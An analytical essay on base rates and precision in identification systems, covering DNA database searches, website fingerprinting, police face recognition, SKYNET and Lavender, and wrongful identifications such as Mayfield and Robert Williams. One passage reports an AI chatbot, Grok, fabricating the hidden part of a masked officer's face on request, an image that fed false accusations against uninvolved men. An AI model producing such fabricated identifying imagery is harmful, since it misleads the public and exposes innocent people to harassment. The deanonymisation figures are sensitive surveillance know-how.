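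A curve that closely fits the measured results can still be wrong for larger numbers of candidates. *Expanding the attack surface*, a study of location and grocery shopping data, found that accuracy followed a cubic in the logarithm of N almost perfectly, and took this as a sign that the attack would work in most practical settings. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) was more careful. Its model estimated that four known points, each a place and time, would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper also proved a lower bound of 22% for four points and 87% for five. This bound is much less likely to be wrong than the estimate because it doesn't depend on the model's shape.

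The type of evidence seems to matter more than the choice of curve. Rocher and colleagues project that one face recognition system would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph among all 7.5 billion people alive. A system that recognised authors by their writing was tested on at most 500 of them, and its accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. Lermen and colleagues' system also works on text, but it uses what people reveal about their lives. Its accuracy declined slowly up to 89,000 candidates, which looks more like the face recognition result. This is a reason to take identification in large pools seriously, even if nobody can yet quantify it.

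### The DNA database dispute

Forensic statisticians argued for years over whether a DNA match should be trusted less if it came from a large database. It seems natural to trust it less, because a larger pool gives a search more chances to match the wrong person.

In 2008 a San Francisco jury convicted John Puckett of murdering Diana Sylvester, a young nurse, in 1972. Investigators had searched California's database of about 338,000 offenders with a degraded DNA sample from the crime scene, and only Puckett's profile matched. The jury heard that an unrelated person had about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching such an incomplete sample. The defence also wanted to present the chance that the search would match somebody even if the killer was not in the database, which was about one in three, but the jury did not hear that figure.

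The defence's figure follows a rule that the US National Research Council recommended in 1996. If the police find a suspect through a database search, the expert should multiply the match probability by the number of profiles searched. Here that gives 338,000 / 1.1 million, or 0.31, which is the expected number of coincidental matches. The chance of at least one such match is slightly lower, at 26%.

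In the same year, the statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that a search that finds only one match slightly strengthens the case against that person, rather than weakening it as the rule implies, because the search also rules out everybody else in the database. For example, if a database contained everybody on Earth and only one person matched, that person would have to be the source. Under the council's rule, the evidence would be worthless, because the expected number of coincidental matches would be in the thousands.

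Anders Stockmarr defended the council's approach in 1999. Nobody suspected Puckett before the search, so the hypothesis "Puckett is the source" exists only because of the match. Stockmarr thought that a fair test needs hypotheses chosen in advance, naturally that the source is in the database or that he is not. A single match is expected if the source is in the database, and otherwise is a coincidence with a probability of roughly N × p. The likelihood ratio is 1 / (N × p), or about 3.3 in Puckett's case. Balding and Donnelly's ratio is slightly more than 1 / p, which in his case is over a million.

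Philip Dawid, in a 2001 reply to Stockmarr, and Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps, in a 2003 paper, showed that both ratios are correct. They apply to different hypotheses and are multiplied by different prior odds. Before the search, the source is far more likely to be one of the 338,000 people in the database than to be Puckett in particular. After the search has excluded everyone else in the database, "the source is in the database" and "Puckett is the source" mean the same thing, so they must have the same probability.

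Suppose, for illustration, that two million men could have committed the murder, that all of them were equally likely to have done it, and that they include everyone in the database.

| | Is the source in the database? | Is Puckett the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 338,000 to 1,662,000, or 0.20 | 1 to about 2 million |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 1.3 million |
| Posterior odds | 0.66 | 0.66 |
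| Probability that Puckett is the source | 40% | 40% |

On these assumptions, the probability that Puckett is innocent is 60%. A juror would be unlikely to guess that from "1 in 1.1 million", and the defence's figure might suggest only one in three. The real probability could be much higher or lower. Puckett had convictions for sexual assault, so his prior odds of guilt were higher than an average man's. Many of the other people in the database had probably been children in 1972 or not yet born, so excluding them added little to the case against him.

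Meester and Sjerps concluded that an expert who reports a likelihood ratio should also show how the posterior odds depend on the prior. Here, the same evidence against the same man can give a ratio of 3.3, which sounds weak, or 1.3 million, which sounds conclusive.

### The same dispute in an identification test

Someone testing an AI system can cause the same confusion. Suppose a system searches a pool of 10,000 people with a recall of 50% and a false-identification rate of 5%, and one query in 100 has a match in the pool. For simplicity, suppose also that the system never mistakes one person in the pool for another.

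An evaluation can treat a reported name as evidence about whether the writer is in the candidate pool. The likelihood ratio is then recall divided by the false-identification rate, which is 10, and the prior odds that the writer is in the pool are 1 to 99.

The other way is to ask whether the person named, say Anna Berg, is the writer. If she is, the system names her 50% of the time. If the writer is outside the pool, the system names someone 5% of the time. Spread evenly over 10,000 people, that is a one in 200,000 chance of naming Berg, so the likelihood ratio is about 100,000. But before the search, the pool had only a 1% chance of containing the writer, and Berg was one of 10,000 people in it, so her prior odds were about one in a million.

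| | Is the writer in the pool? | Is Anna Berg the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 999,999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Posterior odds | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the name is right | 9% | 9% |

Counting the queries gives the same answer. Of 10,000 queries, 100 have a match, and the system names the writer correctly for 50 of them. It also gives a name for 495 of the 9,900 queries without a match, so 50 of the 545 names it gives are correct, or 9%.

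A developer could truthfully report that the system's evidence is 100,000 times more probable if the named person is the writer, or only 10 times more probable, depending on whether they wanted the system to look powerful or harmless. Neither ratio is useful unless the reader knows which hypotheses it compares and which prior odds go with it.

The larger ratio also depends on the assumption that the system spreads its false identifications evenly across candidates. It probably names some people wrongly far more often than others, for example because they have long public biographies that fit many descriptions. If the system wrongly named Berg a hundred times as often as the average candidate, the ratio for her would drop to about 1,000. Unless she was also more likely than others to be the writer, the probability that she wrote the post would then be 0.1% instead of 9%, a difference that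 the average for the whole pool would not show.

Balding and Donnelly's point about exclusion applies only partly to text searches. A complete DNA profile that clearly differs from the sample rules a person out as the source. But a text search with a recall of 50% misses half of the writers who are in the pool, so any of the 9,999 people it didn't name could still be the writer.

The dispute also explains why a larger pool has no single effect on precision. Suppose the pool in this example grows to 100,000, and each wrong candidate is as likely as before to trigger a false identification. The false-identification rate rises from 5% to 40%. If the 90,000 new people could not have written any of the posts, the match prevalence stays at 1% and precision falls from 9% to about 1%. If they are drawn from the same population as the writers, the pool contains ten times as many writers, so the prevalence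 rises to 10% and precision rises slightly, to 12%. Both precision figures are optimistic because they assume that recall stays at 50% and that the system still never confuses two people in the pool.

Enlarging a pool of candidates may add the person being sought, as when a police force adds another region's offenders to its database. When a tester pads a pool with random profiles to make it look realistic, however, all the added candidates are wrong answers.

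## Picking out members of a rare group

When an operator wants to flag members of a group, such as dissidents, a journalist's sources or people on a police watchlist, the base rate is the group's share of the people scanned. The counterpart of the false-identification rate is the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members the system flags.

Suppose a government scans a million accounts for the 100 organisers of a protest movement. The system recognises 90 of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags 90 organisers and about 1,000 other people, so only 8% of those flagged are organisers. Perfect recall would raise this to just 9%. A lower false-positive rate helps much more:

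| False-positive rate | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

When a group is this rare, a flagged person is more likely than not to be a member only if the false-positive rate is below recall multiplied by the base rate, or 0.009% here. A test on 1,000 non-members can't show that the rate is that low, because the true rate could be 0.3% even if the test produced no false flags.

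The same system would do much better at finding a journalist's source among 500 employees who had seen a leaked document. With one source in the group, each employee it flagged would have a 64% chance of being the source.

A watchlist has a definite membership, but who counts as a dissident depends on the definition. A broader definition raises the base rate, so precision can rise even if the system gets no better at distinguishing dissidents from other people.

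### From intrusion alarms to website fingerprinting

Computer security researchers met this problem in software that monitors a network for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If the software catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it also raises about 10 false alarms a day, so two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited more by false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He called the share of alarms that are genuine, also known as precision, the *Bayesian detection rate*.

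Website fingerprinting has the same structure, because visits to a few sensitive pages, such as a whistleblower's blog, make up a small share of all page visits. Most of this research concerns Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit.

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, showed how far earlier researchers had overestimated the threat by leaving out the base rate. They trained a classifier to detect visits to the homepages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, then tested it on about 35,000 other sites. Its accuracy was over 90%, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%, a success by the standards of earlier papers. But if a user picks pages at random from 30,000, only four visits in 30,000 are to monitored pages, so 0.4% of the classifier's detections are right.

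Real users don't pick pages at random, so the researchers also took base rates from the browsing records of 80 paid participants. The four homepages made up 3.5% of visits, which raised precision to 53%. Four less popular pages made up 0.5% of visits. The paper reports a precision of 0.13% for these, but its formula gives about 13%, so the fraction 0.13 was probably misprinted as a percentage. The classifier's recall and false-positive rate were the same in all three calculations.

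In another test, Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 popular sites and ran it on pages that three of the participants had visited. Out of 400 attempts per person, it was right 38, 56 and 3 times. It had no "unknown" option, so it matched every unfamiliar page to the most similar page in its training data. Discarding a classifier's less certain answers removed more than 63% of false positives in their tests. Even if recall stayed the same, this would raise the 0.4% precision to only about 1.1%.

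Wang traced the mistake to how researchers built their tests. Many used similar numbers of sensitive and ordinary visits and calculated precision directly from the results, as if half of users' visits were to sensitive pages. Wang's formula avoids this by using only the error rates from the test and setting r, the ratio of ordinary to sensitive visits, separately. Wang calls the result *r-precision*.

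Wang's *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* used new data and found that the best previous attack had an r-precision of 14% when r was 1,000, while an improved one reached at least 86%. Both figures are higher than in Wang's 2018 draft. The 86% is given as a minimum because such estimates rest on few errors. In an example from the later paper, four false alarms in 80,000 ordinary visits suggest a precision of 90%, but the lower confidence limit is 76%.

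Wang accepted a recall as low as 20% partly because people return to the same pages. If each detection is independent, an attack with that recall has an 89% chance of detecting someone at least once in ten visits. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a person who makes 10,000 ordinary visits has a 63% chance of triggering at least one, even if the rate per visit is only 0.01%. A very low error rate per visit can therefore still mean that most of the people an operator watches are eventually flagged by mistake.

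### How large a world can an attack cover?

Walsh, Barton and Kölsch (2025), in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, turned r-precision around. They studied an eavesdropper who tries to detect when somebody streams one of 60 monitored videos, and asked how many videos a platform could host before precision fell below a chosen level. If viewers are equally likely to watch any video, the answer is roughly

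> largest catalogue = monitored videos × recall × (1 − precision) / (precision × false-positive rate)

At 50% recall, the best version of the attack had a false-positive rate of 0.00008% on ordinary encrypted connections. At least half its detections would be right on a platform with up to 37.5 million videos, or up to 4.8 million over Tor.

The attack was tested on four minutes of traffic, and only about 150 million of the 650 million videos Vimeo hosted in 2023 were that long. With a catalogue of that size, precision would be 20% on ordinary connections and about 3% over Tor.

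The limit of 37.5 million is very uncertain. It is based on a false-positive rate equivalent to about one false alarm in 20 runs on the same 64,000 unmonitored videos, and two or three false alarms would have cut the limit by half or more. The attack also assumes that the eavesdropper collects training data from a similar place on the network. When Walsh and colleagues trained a simpler version in one part of the world and tested it in another, its false-positive rate rose up to 50-fold. Closed-world accuracy stayed above 99%, so a closed-world test would not have revealed the problem.

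More realistic testing doesn't always make an attack look weaker. An earlier study by Cherubin and colleagues used real Tor traffic and found that fingerprinting worked only when the eavesdropper monitored a small set of sites. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the study handicapped the attacker, who had to learn from traffic leaving Tor, which shows a site's domain but not the particular page. In their own test, the attacker made and labelled the training visits to the monitored pages, but all the background traffic came from real Tor users. That test produced the 95.6% precision at a 9% base rate.

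The result is strong evidence that real, messy traffic doesn't defeat the attack. It is weaker evidence about rare visits, because the researchers chose the 9% themselves. They estimate that a random visit has at most a one in 10,000 chance of reaching any of 100 pages as obscure as those they monitored. If all the errors in the test were false alarms about unmonitored pages, precision at that base rate would be about 2%.

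Shadbeh and colleagues also tested a newer version of Tor that splits a user's traffic between two routes. A well-placed attacker still had a recall of 88.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but at a base rate of one visit in 10,000, this too gives a precision below 2%. A stricter threshold might give much higher precision, and the base rate would be higher for an eavesdropper who already had reason to suspect a particular user.

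### False alerts per face and per alert

Police use of live facial recognition shows how much a public claim can depend on its denominator. In these deployments, cameras check passing faces against a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% in London between September 2024 and September 2025, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Deployments in the same period led to 962 arrests.

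The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has the most recent figures, listing each live facial recognition deployment from 6 January to 16 October. Across these deployments, the system scanned roughly 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts, of which 17 were confirmed false. The watchlist usually held about 18,000 people, so the system made about 80 billion comparisons.

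| Denominator | Approximate number | False alerts as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a watchlist entry | 80 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Faces seen | 4.6 million | 0.0004%, or 1 in 270,000 |
| Alerts | 2,880 | 0.6%, or 1 in 170 |

The rate per face measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody after an alert needs the rate per alert, which is one minus precision. The "false alert rate" column in the police record gives the rate per face. In Croydon on 9 January, one alert in nine was false, and the column shows 0.01%. For Uxbridge on 1 October it shows 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. This seems to be the same confusion of fractions and percentages as in the fingerprinting paper.

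The system raised a true alert for about one face in 1,600, so people on the watchlist were rare, but false alerts were about 170 times rarer. Precision can be high despite a low base rate if the false-positive rate is much lower than the base rate.

Precision used to be lower. According to South West Londoner, a local news site, the rate of false alerts in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. These must be shares of alerts rather than of faces scanned, because the Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among three million faces in 2025, or only 0.0004%.

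Two other London trials had similar false alert rates per face but very different precision. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests, with one false alert. The British Transport Police tried the technology at busy railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported in June that the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

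In June, the station trial's precision was zero, while Croydon's was probably above 99%. The stations' false alert rate per face was close to Croydon's, though one error in each trial is too few for a firm comparison. Perhaps hardly anybody on the watchlist passed through the stations, or the cameras missed them. The alert counts don't show which, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. For the same reason, none of these figures measures recall.

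Critics also dispute what should count as a success. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 report were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people officers want to check, such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. The deployments in the 2026 record led to about 1,500 arrests, or 52% of alerts. Because a correct match doesn't always lead to an arrest, precision is about 99% if correct matches count as successes and 52% if only arrests do.

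The 2026 record also counts about 50 alerts as true although the identities are unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, false alerts would rise from 0.6% to about 2.3% of all alerts, which is still low.

An average can hide differences between groups. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, at least eight of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time. If the share was close to the 13.5% in London's 2021 census, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Ten cases can therefore be enough to show that a disparity exists, though they are too few to measure its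 size.

### SKYNET and Lavender

Error rates matter most when flagging someone might contribute to a decision to kill them. The accuracy figures for the two best-known systems of this kind come from leaked documents and anonymous sources, so outsiders can't check them.

In 2015 *The Intercept* published US National Security Agency slides from 2012 about SKYNET, a programme that searched the phone metadata of 55 million people for patterns of travel and phone use typical of al-Qaeda couriers. The slides gave false-positive rates of 0.18% for one version and 0.008% for a better one, both at a setting that missed half the couriers. Applied to 55 million people, these rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false flags. If the population had hypothetically included 1,000 couriers, the better version would have flagged 500 of them, and about 10% of all the people it flagged would have been couriers.

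Even the 0.008% is doubtful. *Ars Technica* reported in 2016 that the agency had tested the system on about 100,000 randomly chosen phone users and only seven known couriers. The 0.008% therefore represents about eight people, and seven couriers are too few to estimate recall reliably.

The slides also showed that SKYNET had given a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied being a member. His job involved travelling to meet militants and interviewing their leaders, so his phone records may well have resembled a courier's. Errors of this kind are concentrated among those of the 55 million people whose legitimate work looks like the behaviour the system is meant to detect.

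The SKYNET slides describe a way to find leads. The false-positive rates are documented, but no published document shows what the agency did with the flags or that a score alone led to a strike. The slides therefore don't establish that SKYNET led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, as *Ars Technica* suggested it might have. Martin Robbins made this objection in *The Guardian* soon after the *Ars Technica* article.

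The claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in 2024. They said the system scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked 37,000 people as suspects. The army reportedly approved it for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

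The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the 90% is a precision, unlike the rates in the SKYNET slides. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have had no affiliation with Hamas, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.16% as a share of Gaza's population. That is close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's weaker version. But with 1,000 couriers among 55 million people, only about 0.5% of the people that version flagged would have been couriers. Lavender's reported precision could be so much higher because its target group was much larger and the population much smaller.

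The 90% also depends on whom the army counted as Hamas. The officers said the definition was sometimes broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. If the check counted those people as correct identifications, the reported precision would have been higher, but the same people would still have been targeted.

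## Wrongful identifications and what caused them

An error rate measures how often a system names the wrong person, but it doesn't explain why people keep believing a wrong identification when other evidence contradicts it. The best-documented cases of this involve fingerprints, DNA and face recognition, because courts, official inquiries and journalists later examined the records.

### A fingerprint from Madrid

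In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators with two usable fingerprints on it and asked other countries for help. An FBI examiner searched databases that covered more than 47 million people. The software returned up to 20 of the most similar prints from each database. Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because of an arrest in his teens, was fourth on one of these lists.

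*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next. The examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's and, as was normal, stopped comparing it with the other candidates on that list. A second examiner, who knew of this conclusion, confirmed it, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI told a judge that the examiner had found more than 15 points of agreement and considered the match a "100% identification".

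Apart from the fingerprint match, investigators found nothing that linked Mayfield to the bombings. They learned that he was a Muslim, had married an Egyptian immigrant, had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute and had contacts with suspected terrorists. They also found no record that he had travelled abroad, which the FBI took in its affidavit to mean that he might have travelled under a false name. Agents and prosecutors had drafted the reference to likely false travel documents before anybody searched his home, and the officials questioned by the inquiry could cite only the fingerprint as evidence for it. In effect, the FBI used the match to dismiss the lack of a travel record, which was some of the best evidence that the match was wrong.

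On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied two days later that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. On 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, a person whom a court can detain to secure their testimony. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, whose thumb matched the other print on the bag. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody.

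Daoud's prints were not in the FBI database, so the search could return only near matches, and it found an exceptionally close one. Ten of the points that the examiners had used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. The examiners then began to see more features in the blurred print because Mayfield's print had them, which the Inspector General called circular reasoning. The upper left part of the blurred print didn't fit Mayfield at all, and they attributed this to a second touch, perhaps by somebody else.

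The court needed to know how likely the source was to be in an American database in the first place, and how often examiners declare a match when the source is missing. The FBI's own description of the match gave neither number, and the inquiry found no systematic study of how rare such similar prints are. The later FBI study of search candidates gives a rough idea. Its examiners recognised 62.6% of true pairs and declared a false match on 0.2% of pairs from different people. If an examiner works through 20 wrong candidates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 4%. A declared match would then be worth this much:

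| Chance that the source is in the database | Chance that a declared match is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The table is only an illustration, because Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's far more closely than a typical search candidate would. But whoever left a print on a bag in Spain could easily have been missing from an American database, and the examiners could not have learned how likely that was by comparing prints, however skilled they were.

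Three FBI examiners and the court's expert all made the same mistake. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of making it, all four would do so about once in 60 billion times, so their errors can't have been independent. All four were looking at the same unusually confusing pair of prints. That alone makes their agreement less surprising, because a pair as hard as the worst one in the fingerprint proficiency test, where 28% of answers were wrong, would mislead four examiners about once in 160 times even if they worked independently. The last three also knew what the first had concluded.

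Nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The second examiner declined to be interviewed. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the FBI's way of verifying matches had caused the error, partly because the court's expert, who had no colleague to please, also agreed with the match. The expert's agreement does count against pressure from colleagues as the cause, but the expert was reviewing a conclusion that the FBI had already announced. The inquiry still recommended blind verification.

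### A DNA match at six points

In 1999, police in Greater Manchester searched Britain's DNA database for the source of a sample from a burglary. The database held the profiles of about 666,000 people who had been arrested, and one profile matched the sample at six loci, the places on the genome that the test compared. Howard's *UK DNA Mismatch*, a press account from soon afterwards, gives the official estimate that such a match had a 1 in 37 million chance of occurring at random.

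The profile belonged to Raymond Easton, a man from Swindon in southern England. According to an article in LCCSA's *In the Media*, a collection by a London solicitors' association, the burglary took place in Bolton, where Easton said he had never been. His Parkinson's disease was so advanced that he could barely dress himself. His DNA was on file because of a family dispute. After he provided an alibi, the laboratory compared the samples at four more loci. The samples didn't match, and the case collapsed.

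The estimate of 1 in 37 million may have been accurate, but it describes a single comparison. The calculation that the defence proposed in the Puckett case shows that about one in 56 searches of 666,000 profiles would match an innocent person if the source wasn't in the database. After a hundred such searches, there would be an 83% chance of at least one false match. British officials blamed the rapid growth of the database, which is true but incomplete, since they could have used the same calculation to predict the problem before it happened.

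Britain had about 29 million men and boys. With a match probability of 1 in 37 million, an average of 0.8 of them besides Easton would share his profile by chance. If every man and boy had been equally likely to be the burglar, Easton would have had about a 56% chance of being the source given the match, before considering his illness or the distance to Bolton. Treating 1 in 37 million as the chance that he was innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy.

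Coincidence rarely causes a false DNA match. Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, collected cases of laboratories contaminating samples, switching labels or misreading results. German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had been found at the scenes of crimes ranging from theft to murder. The DNA came from a worker who helped make the cotton swabs that police used to collect samples. In Las Vegas, a laboratory swapped two men's samples, and the wrong man spent nearly four years in prison.

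A match probability includes none of these errors, although they may be far more common than coincidental matches. Suppose a laboratory reports a false match through a mix-up once in 10,000 comparisons. The likelihood ratio for a reported match then can't exceed about 10,000, even if the probability of a coincidental match is 1 in 37 million. Thompson knew of no adequate data on how often laboratories make such mistakes. The recorded cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because many were discovered by luck. In one, a search in Washington State linked a rape to someone who would have been a toddler at the time. Contamination had caused the match, but investigators might have considered the case solved if that person had been 20 years older.

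At Timothy Durham's trial in Oklahoma, 11 witnesses and credit-card receipts placed him in Dallas on the day of the rape. The jury convicted him anyway, on a DNA match and the young victim's identification, and he received a sentence of 3,000 years. A retest later excluded him and showed that the laboratory had misread the first test. Durham's alibi was strong enough that it should have raised doubts about the DNA match, as Easton's did, but the jury seems to have doubted the alibi because of the match.

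### Arrests after face recognition searches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. *The New York Times* reported that year that police had used a still from the shop's security footage to search about 49 million photographs, and that Williams's driving licence photograph was among the results. The results came with a written warning that they were only an investigative lead and no basis for an arrest. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft picked him out.

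The news site TechYes reports that Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft and spent 30 hours in detention. The mistake became obvious during questioning, when he held the still next to his own face. The police department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work".

Unlike the fingerprint and DNA matches, this one was not presented as certain, but it came with no measure of how weak it was. A search that always returns a list of candidates will produce names even when the right person isn't in the database, so an identification test would put its false-identification rate at 100%. NIST's impressive results are for searches with a threshold, or with photographs of reasonable quality. Detroit needed to know how often the right person is on the list when the picture is as poor as this one, and how often the person an investigator picks from the list is the right one.

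The line-up was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, and the contractor then picked him from the line-up for the same reason. An innocent person selected by the software for his resemblance is very likely to be picked from the line-up too, so the contractor's choice hardly changes the odds that Williams was the man in the footage. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), write that line-ups tainted in this way led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

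They also describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, which is unrelated to Robert Williams's and became public only in 2026. In the winter of 2019–20, somebody impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with the name and photograph of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

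Nobody told the police who had run the search or how, so they didn't know how many faces it had covered or how many other candidates it had returned. The bank investigator told the first county that the name came from face recognition. The other two counties heard only that the bank had "recognized" Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. One search therefore looked like agreement between three investigations. Detectives compared the pictures and thought they looked similar. They didn't check where Williams had been, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and they didn't follow up an unfamiliar name on one of the fraudulent cheques. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

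The more recent arrests are similar. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Yu and Wessler say the police appear not to have checked whether she could have been in the state where the crime took place. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) records that she spent months in jail. Fargo police now face a $10 million lawsuit and deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

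### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

Yu and Wessler listed 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by spring 2026. The total is at least 15, because their list doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. The AI Incident Database also lists Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail after Miami police reportedly used face recognition to link him to another cheque fraud.

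These totals depend heavily on who compiles them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at at least nine in March 2026, weeks before the ACLU listed 14. There is no official register, so each organisation works from lawsuits and news reports.

All the totals are lower bounds. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found eight cases, notes that police rarely have to disclose their use of the technology. Police did not mention using it when they applied for the warrant in Kimberlee Williams's case. A defendant who never learns about a search can't complain about it, and one who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never appear on any list. Cases also surface late. Police arrested Williams in 2021, but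 a list compiled in 2025 would have missed her, and arrests from 2026 may still be unknown in 2030.

Fifteen known wrongful arrests make it hard to maintain that Robert Williams's was an isolated mistake, as supporters of the technology called it. But they don't show how common such mistakes are, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many led to an arrest. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 arrests based mainly on a search result, but 0.01% of 150,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown.

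### The unmasked face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask in frames from a bystander's video. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent in fatal Minneapolis shooting*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Tuquero, 2026), reports that Grok invented the lower part of the face. The resulting image soon circulated with the name Steve Grove.

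At least two men of that name were wrongly accused. One, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. He woke up to many accusations on Facebook, and Facebook's parent company then removed his personal account. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. An X account with more than 155,000 followers accused him and his newspaper of complicity in the shooting, according to Misbar (2026). Journalists identified a different man as the officer, using court records about an earlier incident that government officials had mentioned.

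AI clearly produced the face, but there is no evidence that it produced the name. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026) and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) report that the origin of the name is unclear. Somebody may have put the invented face into a face search engine or noticed a resemblance. PolitiFact found that the gun shop owner did look like the picture, although he pointed out that he had 20 inches of hair. Somebody may also have chosen the name to smear the publisher, whose newspaper described a coordinated disinformation campaign. In that case nobody made an identification error, and better accuracy figures would not have helped.

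Whatever the explanation, the picture was worthless as evidence. The part of the face that Grok invented contained no information about the officer beyond what the visible part already showed, so resembling it made a person no more likely to be the officer (a likelihood ratio of 1). Even a perfect face search engine would have found only the person who looked most like the generated face. The name added to the problem, because even a correct name would have matched everyone who shared it.

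### What better statistics can fix

Coincidence is the easiest cause to deal with, because an analyst can calculate the expected number of false matches before a search and compare more features if that number is too high. The ten-locus test that cleared Easton had about a one in a billion chance of a random match. When the source is missing from a database of the same size, that test would produce a false match in about one in 1,500 searches, instead of one in 56. The calculation has to allow for relatives, though. In Thompson's example, a profile has a one in 250 billion chance of matching an unrelated person, but a one in 81,000 chance of matching a sibling.

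Near matches are harder to predict, but a laboratory can measure how often its staff declare a match when the search returns only lookalikes, and give less weight to matches accordingly. That might have stopped the FBI from claiming 100% certainty about Mayfield, but it would not have shown that he was a lookalike. To discover that, somebody had to take the mismatched part of the print seriously or find Daoud.

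Statistics are less help with contamination and switched samples. Tests with known answers can show how often these errors happen, and a properly calculated likelihood ratio would include that rate, but the rate can't identify which tube has the wrong label. Repeating the analysis catches some of these errors, but if the sample was contaminated before the first test, the second test will reproduce the first result.

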